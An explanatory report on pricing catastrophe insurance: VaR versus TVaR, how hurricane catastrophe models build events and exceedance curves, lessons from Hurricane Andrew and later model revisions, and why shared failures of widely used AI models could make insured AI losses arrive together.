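Critics also say that TVaR is harder than VaR to check against actual losses. A bank can test a daily 99% VaR by counting the days when its losses exceed that figure, which should be about ten in 1,000. TVaR lacks a statistical property that VaR has, and according to Föllmer and Weber, researchers disagree about whether this makes it unsuitable for such tests. The dispute matters little for catastrophes, because an insurer would expect to exceed an annual 99.5% VaR only once in 200 years and so could not test that figure either.

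### Why VaR can penalise pooling

Suppose the guarantor sells a second, independent guarantee with the same terms. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then 1 − 0.996², or about 0.8%. This exceeds 0.5%, so the pair has a 99.5% VaR of $5 billion, although each guarantee alone has a VaR of zero. A regulator that set capital equal to this VaR would require $5 billion from a company holding both guarantees, and nothing from two companies holding one each. A guarantor could therefore avoid the requirement by putting each guarantee in its own subsidiary, and no subsidiary would have to hold capital to pay a claim.

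TVaR doesn't have this problem. Each guarantee has a TVaR of $4 billion, which adds up to $8 billion, but the pair's TVaR is only about $5.02 billion because the two losses almost never happen in the same year. If one event triggered both guarantees, the pair's TVaR would be the full $8 billion. Its VaR would drop back to zero, making the guarantees look safer than if they were independent.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. If ρ(X) is the capital needed for a loss X, the measure is coherent when:

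- a loss that is at least as large in every outcome needs at least as much capital (monotonicity);
- ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so that combining two risks never needs more capital than holding them apart (subadditivity);
- ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any positive h, so that doubling a promise doubles its capital (positive homogeneity);
- adding a certain loss of $1 million raises the capital by $1 million (translation invariance).

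VaR has every property of a coherent risk measure except subadditivity. Föllmer and Weber note that it is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution (at the usual high confidence levels), so a firm with many small, independent risks can use it safely. Acerbi and Tasche therefore go too far when they compare using an incoherent measure to measuring temperature with a barometer. Föllmer and Weber also question positive homogeneity, because it means that a promise acceptable at one size is acceptable at any size. A guarantor that can raise $4 billion after a disaster may be unable to raise $40 billion on any terms. Föllmer and Weber therefore prefer a wider class, convex risk measures, which still never penalise diversification but allow capital to grow faster than the size of the promise.

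A coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the highest expected loss over a set of probability models. For 99.5% TVaR, the set contains every model that makes no outcome more than 200 times as likely as in the original model. The worst of these for the guarantor raises the chance of a $5 billion loss from 0.4% to 80%, which makes the expected loss $4 billion. This is a much harsher adjustment than doubling the probability to allow for market risk.

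Subadditivity concerns capital requirements and doesn't mean an insurer can find its total risk by adding up the parts. Verisk's *Combining Loss Metrics* warns against adding the 1% hurricane loss to the 1% earthquake loss to get the combined 1% loss. Each figure comes from a particular simulated year, and a bad hurricane and a bad earthquake rarely fall in the same year. The modeller has to add the two losses within each simulated year and then rank the totals.

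### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean the worst path in a simulation, the largest possible loss, or a disaster that a supervisor has chosen. The losses in these three cases can be very different.

The worst simulated loss depends on the number of paths. With 100 paths, the chance that none contains the $5 billion loss is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%, so a modeller would most likely report a worst case of zero. With 1,000 paths the chance falls to 1.8%, and with 10,000 it is negligible. If losses have no cap, the worst loss keeps growing as paths are added. If each path contains one event, the smallest event costs $1 billion and the tail index is 1.5, the worst loss is typically about $130 billion in 1,000 paths and $13 trillion in a million. A reader who sees only the worst loss cannot tell whether an increase comes from more risk or more paths.

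The largest possible loss can be calculated without probabilities. It is $5 billion for the guarantee, because of its cap, and also $5 billion for an insurer with 200 AI policies that each have a $25 million limit. The Lloyd's Market Association guide recommends keeping such totals as a check on the models. The totals are often too pessimistic for capital planning because they assume that every policy pays in full at once, which is absurd for 10,000 bakeries in different towns but much less so for 200 firms that rely on the same AI model.

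Supervisors can instead name a disaster and ask insurers what it would cost them. Lloyd's (2017) describes the marine version of its Realistic Disaster Scenarios, as revised in 2016. In one scenario, a cruise ship carrying 2,000 passengers and 800 staff and crew collides in US waters with a fully laden tanker. In the other, a US-owned cruise ship with 4,000 passengers and 1,500 staff and crew sinks. Because every insurer considers the same event, the supervisor can add up the answers to find the market's total exposure. But the scenario has no probability, so the result cannot directly set a price. Insurers may also cut their exposure to the named disaster without cutting their exposure to similar ones. Lloyd's combined the scenarios with a study of total ship losses, intended partly to help marine insurers build exceedance curves.

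### From a tail statistic to a price

Investors who supply an insurer's capital could lose it, so they want a higher return than they would get on safe bonds. The insurer recovers this cost by adding a risk load to the expected loss. One common rule is:

premium = expected loss + k × (TVaR − expected loss)

Here k is the extra annual return that investors demand. The premium covers the expected loss, and capital covers the rest of the TVaR. For the guarantee at k = 8%, the premium is $20 million + 0.08 × ($4,000 million − $20 million), or about $338 million a year, which is 17 times the expected loss.

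The multiple of 17 has nothing to do with AI. For any all-or-nothing loss with a probability of 0.5% or less, 99.5% TVaR is exactly 200 times the expected loss, so the premium is 1 + 0.08 × 199, or 16.9, times the expected loss. The price therefore depends heavily on which tail statistic the insurer puts into the rule:

| Tail statistic | Amount | Premium at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% VaR | $0 | $18 million |
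| 99% TVaR | $2 billion | $178 million |
| 99.5% TVaR | $4 billion | $338 million |
| 99.6% TVaR | $5 billion | $418 million |

With VaR, the rule gives a price below the expected loss. With 99.5% TVaR, a disaster in the first year would leave the guarantor several hundred million dollars short, because it would owe $5 billion but have only the $4 billion of TVaR and the rest of its premium. Only a level of 99.6% or higher provides enough capital to pay the claim in full.

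Pooled independent risks need a much smaller load. An insurer covering 10,000 independent bakeries, each with a 1% chance of a $200,000 fire, also has an expected loss of $20 million. Its 99.5% TVaR is about $26 million, so the rule gives a total premium of about $20.5 million. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point about electricity networks, where risks with similar expected losses can require very different amounts of capital.

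An insurer with unrelated business can charge less for the guarantee too, because the same capital can back several policies that are unlikely to pay out together. Suppose it already covers hurricanes and has a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion loss. Its 99.5% TVaR is $20 billion before it sells the guarantee. After the sale, the worst 0.5% of years all still include the hurricane loss. The hurricane loss and the guaranteed loss occur together in only 0.004% of all years, which is 0.8% of the worst 0.5%.

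The guarantee therefore raises the insurer's TVaR by 0.8% × $5 billion, or $40 million. Under the rule, the premium is then $20 million + 0.08 × ($40 million − $20 million), or about $22 million, instead of $338 million.

This calculation treats the guarantee as if it were sold last, so the hurricane customers pay for nearly all of the capital. If the insurer had sold the guarantee first, it would have needed $4 billion for that and about $16 billion more for the hurricanes. The total is the same either way, and insurers have to choose how to divide it. A specialist AI insurer has no other customers to share the cost with, which puts it at a disadvantage if it carries the risk itself.

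The discount also depends on the other business being unrelated to the AI disaster. Suppose the $20 billion loss came from cyber policies instead of hurricanes, and the AI disaster always triggered it. The guarantor would then pay $5 billion in 0.4% of years, all of them among the worst 0.5%. The guarantee would add the full $4 billion to the insurer's TVaR, and the premium would return to $338 million.

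## How catastrophe models generate their events

The guarantee's $5 billion loss and its 0.4% annual chance were assumptions. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers get such numbers from a catastrophe model, a simulation that generates possible disasters and computes what each would cost a set of insured parties. Hurricane models are among the oldest, and models for other perils have mostly the same parts.

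### From storm records to simulated storms

Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, explained why past hurricane losses are a poor guide to future ones, even after adjusting for inflation. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates put the cost of a repeat above $30 billion, because far more property stood in the area by the 1980s. The strength of an earthquake or a storm doesn't depend on how much property is nearby, so physical records of past events stay useful after their loss figures are out of date.

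Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) the following year, therefore simulated the storms themselves and applied them to current buildings. Her model ran through 2,000 years of hurricanes. For each year, the computer took these steps:

1. Draw the number of hurricanes that reach the US coast. The records from 1900 to 1985 contained 113 landfalls, and the curve she fitted to them gives an average of 1.3 a year and no landfall in 31% of years.
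2. Draw where each one comes ashore. Some stretches of coast had no recorded hurricane, but that could be luck, so she smoothed the counts across neighbouring stretches.
3. Draw its central pressure (lower pressure means stronger winds), the radius of its strongest winds, its forward speed and the angle at which it meets the coast. Meteorologists set upper and lower bounds for these, partly by judgement, and the computer redrew any value outside them.
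4. Calculate the highest wind speed in each zip code, which falls with distance from the band of strongest winds and with time since landfall.

The part of a catastrophe model that generates events is called the hazard. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) describes how modellers still copy and vary a few hundred historical records to produce tens of thousands of simulated events. The resulting catalogue gives each storm a track, a strength and an annual rate, which is how many times a year the modeller expects it to happen.

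The other parts of the model calculate losses from the wind speeds. The Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission's *Full Commission Meeting* (2011) includes a presentation on them by Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR's main rival. Exposure is the insurer's list of the buildings it covers, with each one's address, construction, age, height and floor area. If the insurer doesn't know the type of roof, the model assumes the mix typical of the county. Vulnerability curves give the average damage to each kind of building at each wind speed. The financial terms are the deductibles, limits and reinsurance. If a storm brings 120 mph winds to a wooden house insured for $300,000, and the curve gives 10% damage, the loss is $30,000. After a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $24,000.

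Two identical houses in the same wind can suffer very different damage, so RMS also draws the damage from a distribution around the average. This matters most for high layers. If a factory's damage in a given storm is equally likely to be $1 million or $7 million, the average is $4 million. A model that used only the average would show no loss to a layer that starts at $5 million, but the layer would pay $2 million half the time.

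Within one model, modellers don't have to specify how losses at different houses are correlated. Each simulated storm covers a whole area, so it damages neighbouring houses together but hardly ever damages both a house in Texas and one in Maine. But Gao notes that modellers build a separate model for each region and peril and set the correlations between models by hand, which can miss influences such as El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that shifts the weather in many regions at once.

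### From storms to simulated years

A small catalogue shows how the results become a price. A regional insurer faces three possible storms:

| Storm | Annual rate | Insurer's loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong, hits the city | 0.01 | $900 million | $9 million |
| B: strong, lands 50 miles away | 0.02 | $300 million | $6 million |
| C: weak, hits the city | 0.10 | $40 million | $4 million |

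This is an event loss table. The last column adds up to $19 million, the average annual loss, which is the insurer's expected loss from hurricanes in one year.

A year can bring more than one storm. The computer therefore draws how many times each storm occurs in each of, say, 10,000 simulated years, and adds up the losses to make a year loss table. The five years below, picked to show the range, include the payout from a reinsurance contract that covers $100 million of annual losses above the first $250 million:

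| Storms in the year | Total loss | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| C | $40 million | $0 |
| B | $300 million | $50 million |
| B and C | $340 million | $90 million |
| A | $900 million | $100 million |

About 8,780 of the 10,000 years have no storm, and the average annual loss across all 10,000 is about $19 million. Ranking the years' total losses from largest to smallest gives the exceedance curve. About 100 years have losses of at least $900 million, 296 have at least $300 million and 1,219 have at least $40 million, so the annual chances of losses at least that large are about 1%, 3% and 12%.

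Real catalogues give similarly lopsided results. Clark ran her model for a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured property. The company's expected loss was $9 million a year, but its losses exceeded $118 million in one year out of a hundred.

### Why a model can price a storm nobody has seen

No insurer has 500 years of claims, yet these models give 500-year losses. The case for trusting them rests on five premises:

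1. Rare storms come from the same process as common ones. A hurricane that destroys Miami combines ingredients that other storms have shown separately, such as very low pressure and a landfall near a city.
2. Physics limits these ingredients and links them. Storms weaken over land and cool water. The most intense ones also tend to have a smaller radius, so a model that drew strength and size independently would generate too many storms that are both fierce and huge.
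3. The odds change slowly enough for the storms since 1900 to be a guide to next year's.
4. Insurers know which buildings are in the way, and engineers can learn from ordinary storms how much damage a given wind does.
5. Storms don't react to precautions. If one town strengthens its roofs, the next hurricane won't head for another town instead.

If all five hold, the modeller can combine the ingredients in ways that have not occurred, and estimate how often each combination should happen and what it would cost.

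Even for hurricanes, insurers dispute the premise that the odds change slowly. Clark's model used fixed probabilities. In the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), which covers the largest commercial insurers in a major reinsurance centre, 74% of respondents used a near-term hurricane rate that allows for the Atlantic's warm phase since the mid-1990s. The other 26% used the long-term rate.

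For AI, the premise about exposure looks easiest to satisfy, since an insurer can ask each client which foundation model it uses. The premise about slow change looks much harder to satisfy, because developers replace their models within months and human attackers react to precautions. The most important question is probably whether a catastrophe would come from the same process as ordinary AI errors. If it would not, insurers could learn little about the probability of a catastrophe from even a long record of chatbot mistakes.

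### Hurricane Andrew

Few insurers accepted this reasoning until Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992. The costliest hurricane before then, Hugo in 1989, had cost them $4 billion. Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) reports that reinsurers priced largely by an insurer's market share and considered county-level data unusually detailed.

Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August. Within hours, AIR faxed its clients a loss estimate of $13 billion. In Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022), Clark recalls that one client bet her £5 the storm would not cost the industry more than $6 billion, and that she and her colleagues doubted their own figure. Insurers eventually paid about $15.5 billion.

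Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, report that Hurricane Andrew contributed to the closure of 11 insurers and badly depleted about 30 more. PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012) cites eight insolvencies, plus "technical" ones in which a parent company had to rescue a subsidiary. The counts may differ only because the sources use different definitions.

In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) argued that nothing about the storm should have surprised them. Its top winds were almost identical to Hugo's, but Hugo had hit South Carolina, while Andrew hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as that whole state. Before August 1992, insurers could have known that such winds were possible and how many people lived in Dade County, but they had never seen the two together. Losses also depend heavily on a storm's exact track. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five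 Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* (2017) estimated that a repeat of Andrew would cost about $56 billion, and that a similar storm landing eight miles farther north would cost more than $138 billion.

Hurricane Andrew made catastrophe models standard, first among reinsurers and then among ordinary insurers. AIR already knew the storm's track and strength when it estimated the losses, so Andrew tested the model's exposure data and damage curves but not its annual storm rates, which matter just as much to a price. AIR's estimate was also about 16% too low. Andrew therefore provided much stronger evidence that the industry's old method was bad than that the new one was accurate.

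### Later misses

Hurricane Katrina exposed an error in the physics of storm surge models in 2005. The models calculated the surge from a hurricane's strength at landfall. Katrina had weakened to category 3 by landfall but brought the surge of a category 5 storm, because the water had built up while the storm was still at sea. RMS later replaced the landfall calculation with a simulation of the surge over the storm's whole life.

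Models can also get the financial terms wrong. Insurers that cover only wind often pay for some water damage, which modellers call surge leakage, and the RMS model left surge out unless the user switched it on. Still, Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, none because of Katrina. They credit catastrophe models, though AIR sells such models and the federal flood insurance programme also paid for much of the water damage.

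The main commercial models did not include the 2011 floods in Thailand. Water covered industrial estates north of Bangkok, where many Japanese manufacturers had factories, and insurers paid more than $10 billion. However accurate a model is for hurricanes, it can't estimate losses from floods it leaves out. In 2024, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority, commercial models could handle 88% of Bermuda insurers' catastrophe exposure. Insurers often build their own models for the rest.

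In 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, which raised the average annual loss for Louisiana from $710 million to $1,066 million. RMS had not changed how many hurricanes reach land. Most of the increase came from a new estimate of how quickly they weaken afterwards. RMS had detailed data on this for only the last 20 years, so it used a numerical weather model to simulate more than 1,000 years of landfalls. It found that many storms stay strong further inland than version 10 had assumed. The changes for homes varied widely by state:

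| State | Version 10, average annual loss | Version 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $691 million | $1,213 million | +76% |
| Louisiana | $453 million | $643 million | +42% |
| Mississippi | $155 million | $150 million | −3% |
| Alabama | $244 million | $162 million | −34% |
| Florida | $4,528 million | $4,034 million | −11% |

Louisiana officials told RMS that it had been off by 50% the year before. RMS replied that it had not been wrong, but now had more claims data and better science. Both versions of the model used the same buildings and rate of landfalls, so the increase came from a change in what RMS believed. Such doubt about the numbers and assumptions fed into a simulation is called parameter uncertainty.

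### How modellers check their work

A catastrophe model produces a distribution of annual losses over centuries, and Clark conceded in 1986 that "there are no actual data to compare to the model output". She proposed testing the model's assumptions separately. Modellers can compare simulated storms with historical ones, and damage curves with actual claims where they know which buildings the insurer covered. She warned against adjusting a model to match a few past disasters, because so much of any single loss is due to chance.

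Regulators and vendors still check models piece by piece. In Florida, a state commission must approve a hurricane model before insurers can use it in rate filings. The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model's 2011 submission reported tests of how well the model's curves fit the records, how sensitive its output is to each input, and whether it reproduces the losses from known hurricanes. RMS compared version 11 of its U.S. hurricane models with more than 20 hurricanes that had cost insurers over $180 billion in total, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011). That is a reasonable test of average losses, but these storms, all since 1985, cannot confirm an estimate of a 250-year loss.

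One storm can still be strong evidence against a model. When Hurricane Ike crossed Texas in 2008, it brought inland winds that version 10 of RMS's model estimated would occur less than once in 500 years. Either Ike was extremely rare or version 10 understated inland winds. RMS revised the model, and version 11 gave those winds a more plausible return period. But RMS built version 11 using storm and claims data up to 2008, so Ike was not an independent test of it. Louisiana officials also asked how far the model's results typically were from an individual insurer's actual losses, and RMS promised to answer in a later document.

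### Rival models and shared errors

An RMS manager estimated in Intelligent Insurer's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) that version 11 also roughly doubled the expected loss on catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. That made the RMS figures about twice those of rival firms. The rating agency S&P downgraded 11 bonds, but their prices hardly moved.

Investors had usually demanded a yearly return, above the rate on safe assets, of twice the modelled expected loss plus 5 percentage points. A bond with a 1% expected loss under version 10 therefore paid 7% above the safe rate. If version 11 raised its expected loss to 2%, investors accepted 0.9 × 2% + 5.1%, or 6.9%. The manager, whose company sells models, concluded that investors trusted them to rank bonds by risk but not to measure the risk itself. Five of the original seven points didn't depend on the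 model, which left investors a margin when it changed.

Insurers also add a percentage to the model's output as a cushion. In Bermuda, this cushion averaged 11.9% in 2024, up from 6.6% in 2020, and more than half of insurers estimated it rather than deriving it by analysis. A 12% cushion would have covered less than a quarter of version 11's increase for Louisiana.

Insurers can also protect themselves by using several models, but fewer do so now. In 2011, 39% of the insurers in the Bermuda survey used one commercial model and 21% used three. By 2024, half used only AIR's model, 37% used only RMS's, 13% used both, and none used three. About 41% also had their own model. The Bermuda regulator warns that if the commercial models underestimate losses, the whole industry may hold too little capital.

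In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) tested how much it matters whether insurers share a risk model. They simulated markets of hundreds of insurers and reinsurers using between one and four risk models. The models were equally accurate on average, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. Every version of the market faced the same catastrophes. With one shared model, there were 4,212 episodes in which more than 10% of firms failed, compared with 1,561 when firms were divided among four models. The shared model also left about 50% more customers without insurance.

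The size of this benefit depends on the assumption that each model is wrong about a different region. Real vendors learn from the same few hundred storms, so they may make the same mistakes. AIR's 2011 update also raised its estimates of inland losses (PropertyCasualty360, 2011), which suggests that the two leading models had both underestimated them.

Larger safety margins protect insurers even when every model is wrong in the same way. In runs with half the usual margin, the market with one model had 22,486 of these mass failures. Using four models cut that to 10,323, but restoring the usual margin with one model cut it to 4,212.

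## Why losses from AI may arrive together

Two firms on different continents and in different industries may lose money in the same week because they rely on the same AI model. A hurricane model uses the track of each simulated storm to determine which houses are damaged together, but insurers have no equivalent for firms that use AI. An insurer that treats these firms' losses as independent can set a price several times too low, as an exact calculation for a simple portfolio shows.

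### A thousand firms and one shared failure

An insurer covers 1,000 firms against AI errors. Each policy has a limit of $10 million, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of a loss that reaches the limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, so its expected loss is $100 million. That figure is the same whether or not the losses are related.

If the losses are independent, the insurer has more than 19 claims in about one year in 300. Its 99.5% VaR is $190 million, and its TVaR, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, is $202 million. With the same 8% capital charge as before, the premium is $108 million, or $108,000 per firm.

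Now suppose that some of the risk comes from a shared failure, such as a faulty update to a widely used model. It has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, and when it happens, each firm has a 50% chance of a full loss. This adds 0.2 percentage points to each firm's annual risk, so the chance of an ordinary loss has to fall from 1% to about 0.8% to keep the total at 1%. To simulate a year, the computer takes these steps:

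1. Draw whether the shared failure happens.
2. If it does, draw for each firm whether the failure hits it.
3. Draw for each firm whether it has an ordinary loss.
4. Add up the losses, counting each firm at most once because of its limit.

In 249 years out of 250 there is no shared failure, and the insurer has about eight claims. In the remaining year it has about 504, which cost $5.04 billion. The worst 0.5% of years therefore consist of the 0.4% with a shared failure and another 0.1% without one, which have about 19 claims each. TVaR is (0.4 × $5,040 million + 0.1 × $190 million) / 0.5, or $4.07 billion. The premium rises to $418 million, although each firm is as risky as before.

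VaR falls to $180 million because the shared failure, which has a 0.4% chance, lies beyond the 99.5% level, and because losses in ordinary years are slightly lower. If the shared failure had a 0.6% chance, VaR would rise to about $4.9 billion.

The 50% is a guess, and the price depends heavily on it:

| Chance that the failure hits a given firm | Claims in a failure year | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% TVaR | Premium |
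|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared failure | – | $190 million | $202 million | $108 million |
| 5% | 59 | $210 million | $518 million | $133 million |
| 10% | 109 | $200 million | $912 million | $165 million |
| 25% | 257 | $200 million | $2.10 billion | $260 million |
| 50% | 504 | $180 million | $4.07 billion | $418 million |
| 100% | 1,000 | $150 million | $8.03 billion | $735 million |

The expected loss is $100 million in every row, but a regulator who looked only at VaR would rank the most dangerous portfolio as the safest.

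Adding customers doesn't help much either. If the insurer covers 10,000 firms with $1 million limits instead, TVaR for independent losses falls from $202 million to about $130 million. With the shared failure at 50%, it falls only from $4.07 billion to $4.05 billion.

The insurer's own claims record would probably not reveal the risk of a shared failure. There is an 89% chance that 30 years pass without one, and in those years the insurer would have about eight claims a year instead of the long-run average of ten. An actuary who relied on that record would underestimate average annual claims by about a fifth.

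### Tail dependence and copulas

Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together, runs from −1 to 1. In the portfolio with a 50% shared failure, the correlation between any two firms' losses is only about 0.1, yet TVaR increases twentyfold. Correlation averages over all years, but the insurer needs to know what happens in the worst ones.

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, even where ordinary losses look unrelated. For two losses X and Y, it starts from a conditional probability: given that X has exceeded a level that it exceeds only once in 100 years, how likely is it that Y has exceeded its own 1-in-100-year level? The coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the level becomes more and more extreme:

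λ = lim P(Y > G⁻¹(u) | X > F⁻¹(u)) as u approaches 1

F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the losses that X and Y stay below with probability u. Suppose two insurers each hold a portfolio like the one above and are exposed to the same failure. In years without that failure, their claims are unrelated, and a chart of their losses from those years would look like random scatter. But if one has a 1-in-250-year loss, the other almost certainly has one too.

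Modellers often describe such links with a copula, a function that joins separate probability curves into a joint one. For two losses X and Y with probability curves F and G, the copula C gives P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)). The modeller can then choose a curve for each loss and decide separately how the losses move together.

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula. The computer draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the loss at that percentile on the corresponding curve. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, calls this method NORTA, short for "normal to anything".

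The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence unless the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, if X exceeds its 1-in-100-year level, Y does so 13% of the time. At the 1-in-1,000-year level this probability falls to 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero. X and Y can both be extreme only if their shared part is extreme, and extreme values become rarer very quickly under a normal distribution. A Student t copula adds a random factor that occasionally magnifies both X and Y. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean fatter tails), the probability never falls below about 25%. Banks widely used the Gaussian copula to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis, when far more borrowers defaulted together than the banks had allowed for.

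In the 1,000-firm portfolio, a Gaussian copula can reproduce both the 1% chance per firm and the 0.1 correlation between firms if its underlying normal variables have a correlation of about 0.45. But it produces more than 450 claims in only about one year in 2,000, whereas the shared failure causes that many once in 250 years. A reinsurer using it to price a layer starting at $4.5 billion would underestimate its chance of paying by a factor of almost nine. Because the copula spreads the linked losses over many moderately bad years, its VaR of $2.1 billion is far above the true $180 million, while its TVaR of $3.1 billion is too low.

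This comparison favours the copula because it assumes the modeller knows that the correlation is 0.1. An insurer that estimated the correlation from years without a shared failure would get zero, and any copula fitted to those years would give the same price as if losses were independent. Simulating the failure directly has the advantage that the modeller must state how often it happens and how many firms it hits, so others can dispute both numbers.

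### How AI could link the losses

The 50% is the product of three shares: the share of insured firms that rely on the faulty system, the share of those that use it for a task where the fault appears, and the share of those that suffer a loss before somebody catches the fault. If these are 40%, 50% and 25%, a shared failure causes losses at 5% of insured firms.

When there are fewer suppliers, a larger share of firms rely on the same system. cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* reports that, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re, three providers controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. Firms that buy AI from different developers may therefore still depend on the same data centres. The newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap* says corporate use of AI is concentrated on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

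A large group of customers can lose the same AI service at once even without a technical fault. In 2026 many organisations lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models almost overnight. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a security director at the company Origina, attributes this to a single outside decision in a dispute over export controls. The piece gives no figure for the losses, and many firms may only have worked more slowly for a while.

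Vendors often limit their liability in contracts with customers, according to a white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that Bolivar summarises in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Much of the cost of a faulty update therefore stays with the customers and reaches their insurers as hundreds of separate claims, rather than as the one very large claim that might be made against a fully liable vendor.

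One fault can also reach the same insurer through several policies. The five mechanisms in RAND's report are of this kind. RAND drew on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and found that misinformation dominated the incidents while lawsuits centred on intellectual property. An insurer that tracked only lawsuits would therefore misjudge which failures are most common. If half of the 1,000 firms also held a $10 million directors' liability policy with the same insurer, and shareholders sued whenever the AI caused a large loss, the cost of a shared failure would rise from $5.04 billion to $7.56 billion with no new customers.

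### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms that use different models could still suffer losses at the same time if the models fail in the same way. Researchers can measure how similarly models fail by giving many of them the same multiple-choice questions and checking whether they choose the same wrong answers.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 questions. Every model got the same 160 wrong. Some questions are hard, so choosing the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of correlated errors than missing the same question. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. But all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, in which case the models agreed because they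 were right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models on two public leaderboards often gave the same wrong answers. On one leaderboard, two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But the paper's authors knew of no public link between a Google model and a model from the company Writer, and those two agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, so a customer who switched between them for safety would have gained almost nothing.

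The same paper found that more accurate models had more similar errors. If this continues, better models will cause fewer losses at individual firms, but a larger share of the remaining losses will occur together. In the 1,000-firm example, fewer ordinary losses would lower the expected loss, but a $5 billion year could still occur.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models often made the same mistakes. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If the 15 models had each been right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed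 to pick it.

These experiments are good evidence that buying from different developers doesn't make firms' errors independent. They are much weaker evidence about insured losses, because each model had to answer the same questions, whereas a hospital and a shipping company ask different ones. An error that all models share from the start would cause a steady trickle of claims, so the losses would arrive together only if something triggered them at the same time. A change in the law could do this, because every model trained before the change would keep giving the old rule. An attack that works on several models could also do it, as could a court ruling that firms are liable for a common kind of AI error.

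The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen reached a similar conclusion by interviewing experts. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that their study distinguishes concentration, where many firms use the same provider, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail for similar reasons, such as shared training data. The study warns that using several providers can give firms a false sense of security. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the connection may emerge through a pattern of claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits at unrelated organisations, rather than through a single breakdown.

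The researchers conducted 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich executives. The interviews record informed opinion, mostly from one insurer, and cannot show how often correlated failures happen. The benchmark studies are better evidence that different models share weaknesses. The interviews add a plausible account of how an insurer would discover those shared weaknesses, probably long after it had sold the policies.

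### Does a shared failure fail the test of insurability?

Leung and colleagues give these reasons for finding that a shared failure breaks three of their six conditions for insurance:

| Condition | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Customers don't choose when a provider's model fails |
| The insurer can estimate probability and size | Partly met | Providers publish incident reports, but serious failures are rare |
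| Losses are independent | Not met | Every firm using the model is exposed at the same moment |
| The worst loss has a bound | Not met | The number of firms using the model is large and growing |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Not met | Covering the worst correlated loss would cost more than customers would pay |
| The insured does not cause the loss on purpose | Met | Customers don't control the provider |

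Leung and colleagues are clearly right that losses from AI aren't independent, but this alone doesn't make them uninsurable, since neighbours' hurricane losses aren't independent either and are still insured. They reply that a hurricane has an external trigger and a measurable strength, whereas a model's failure has no obvious scale of severity. This makes the risk harder to model and to write into a contract, but insurers could still price a shared failure if they knew its probability and reach.

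The argument about the worst loss is weaker. The harm to society may have no clear limit, but an insurer's loss is limited if its policies have limits. The insurer in the example cannot owe more than $10 billion, and it could cap its total payout for any one event below that. Silent cover is a harder case, because insurers may not know how many older policies a single failure would trigger.

Whether customers would accept the premium depends on who sells the cover. The $418 million price works out to $418,000 per firm for $10 million of cover. If the insurer had to hold capital against all 1,000 policies paying out at once, each firm's price would be about $892,000. Many firms would refuse to pay that, although Leung and colleagues don't estimate what firms would pay. As with the $5 billion guarantee, a reinsurer that also covers hurricanes could charge much less.

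AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times he thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but doubts they can price a fault in a widely used model that triggers thousands of claims at once. The $5.04 billion loss in the example comes from only 504 claims, yet it is at least ten times the amount he thinks insurers could absorb.

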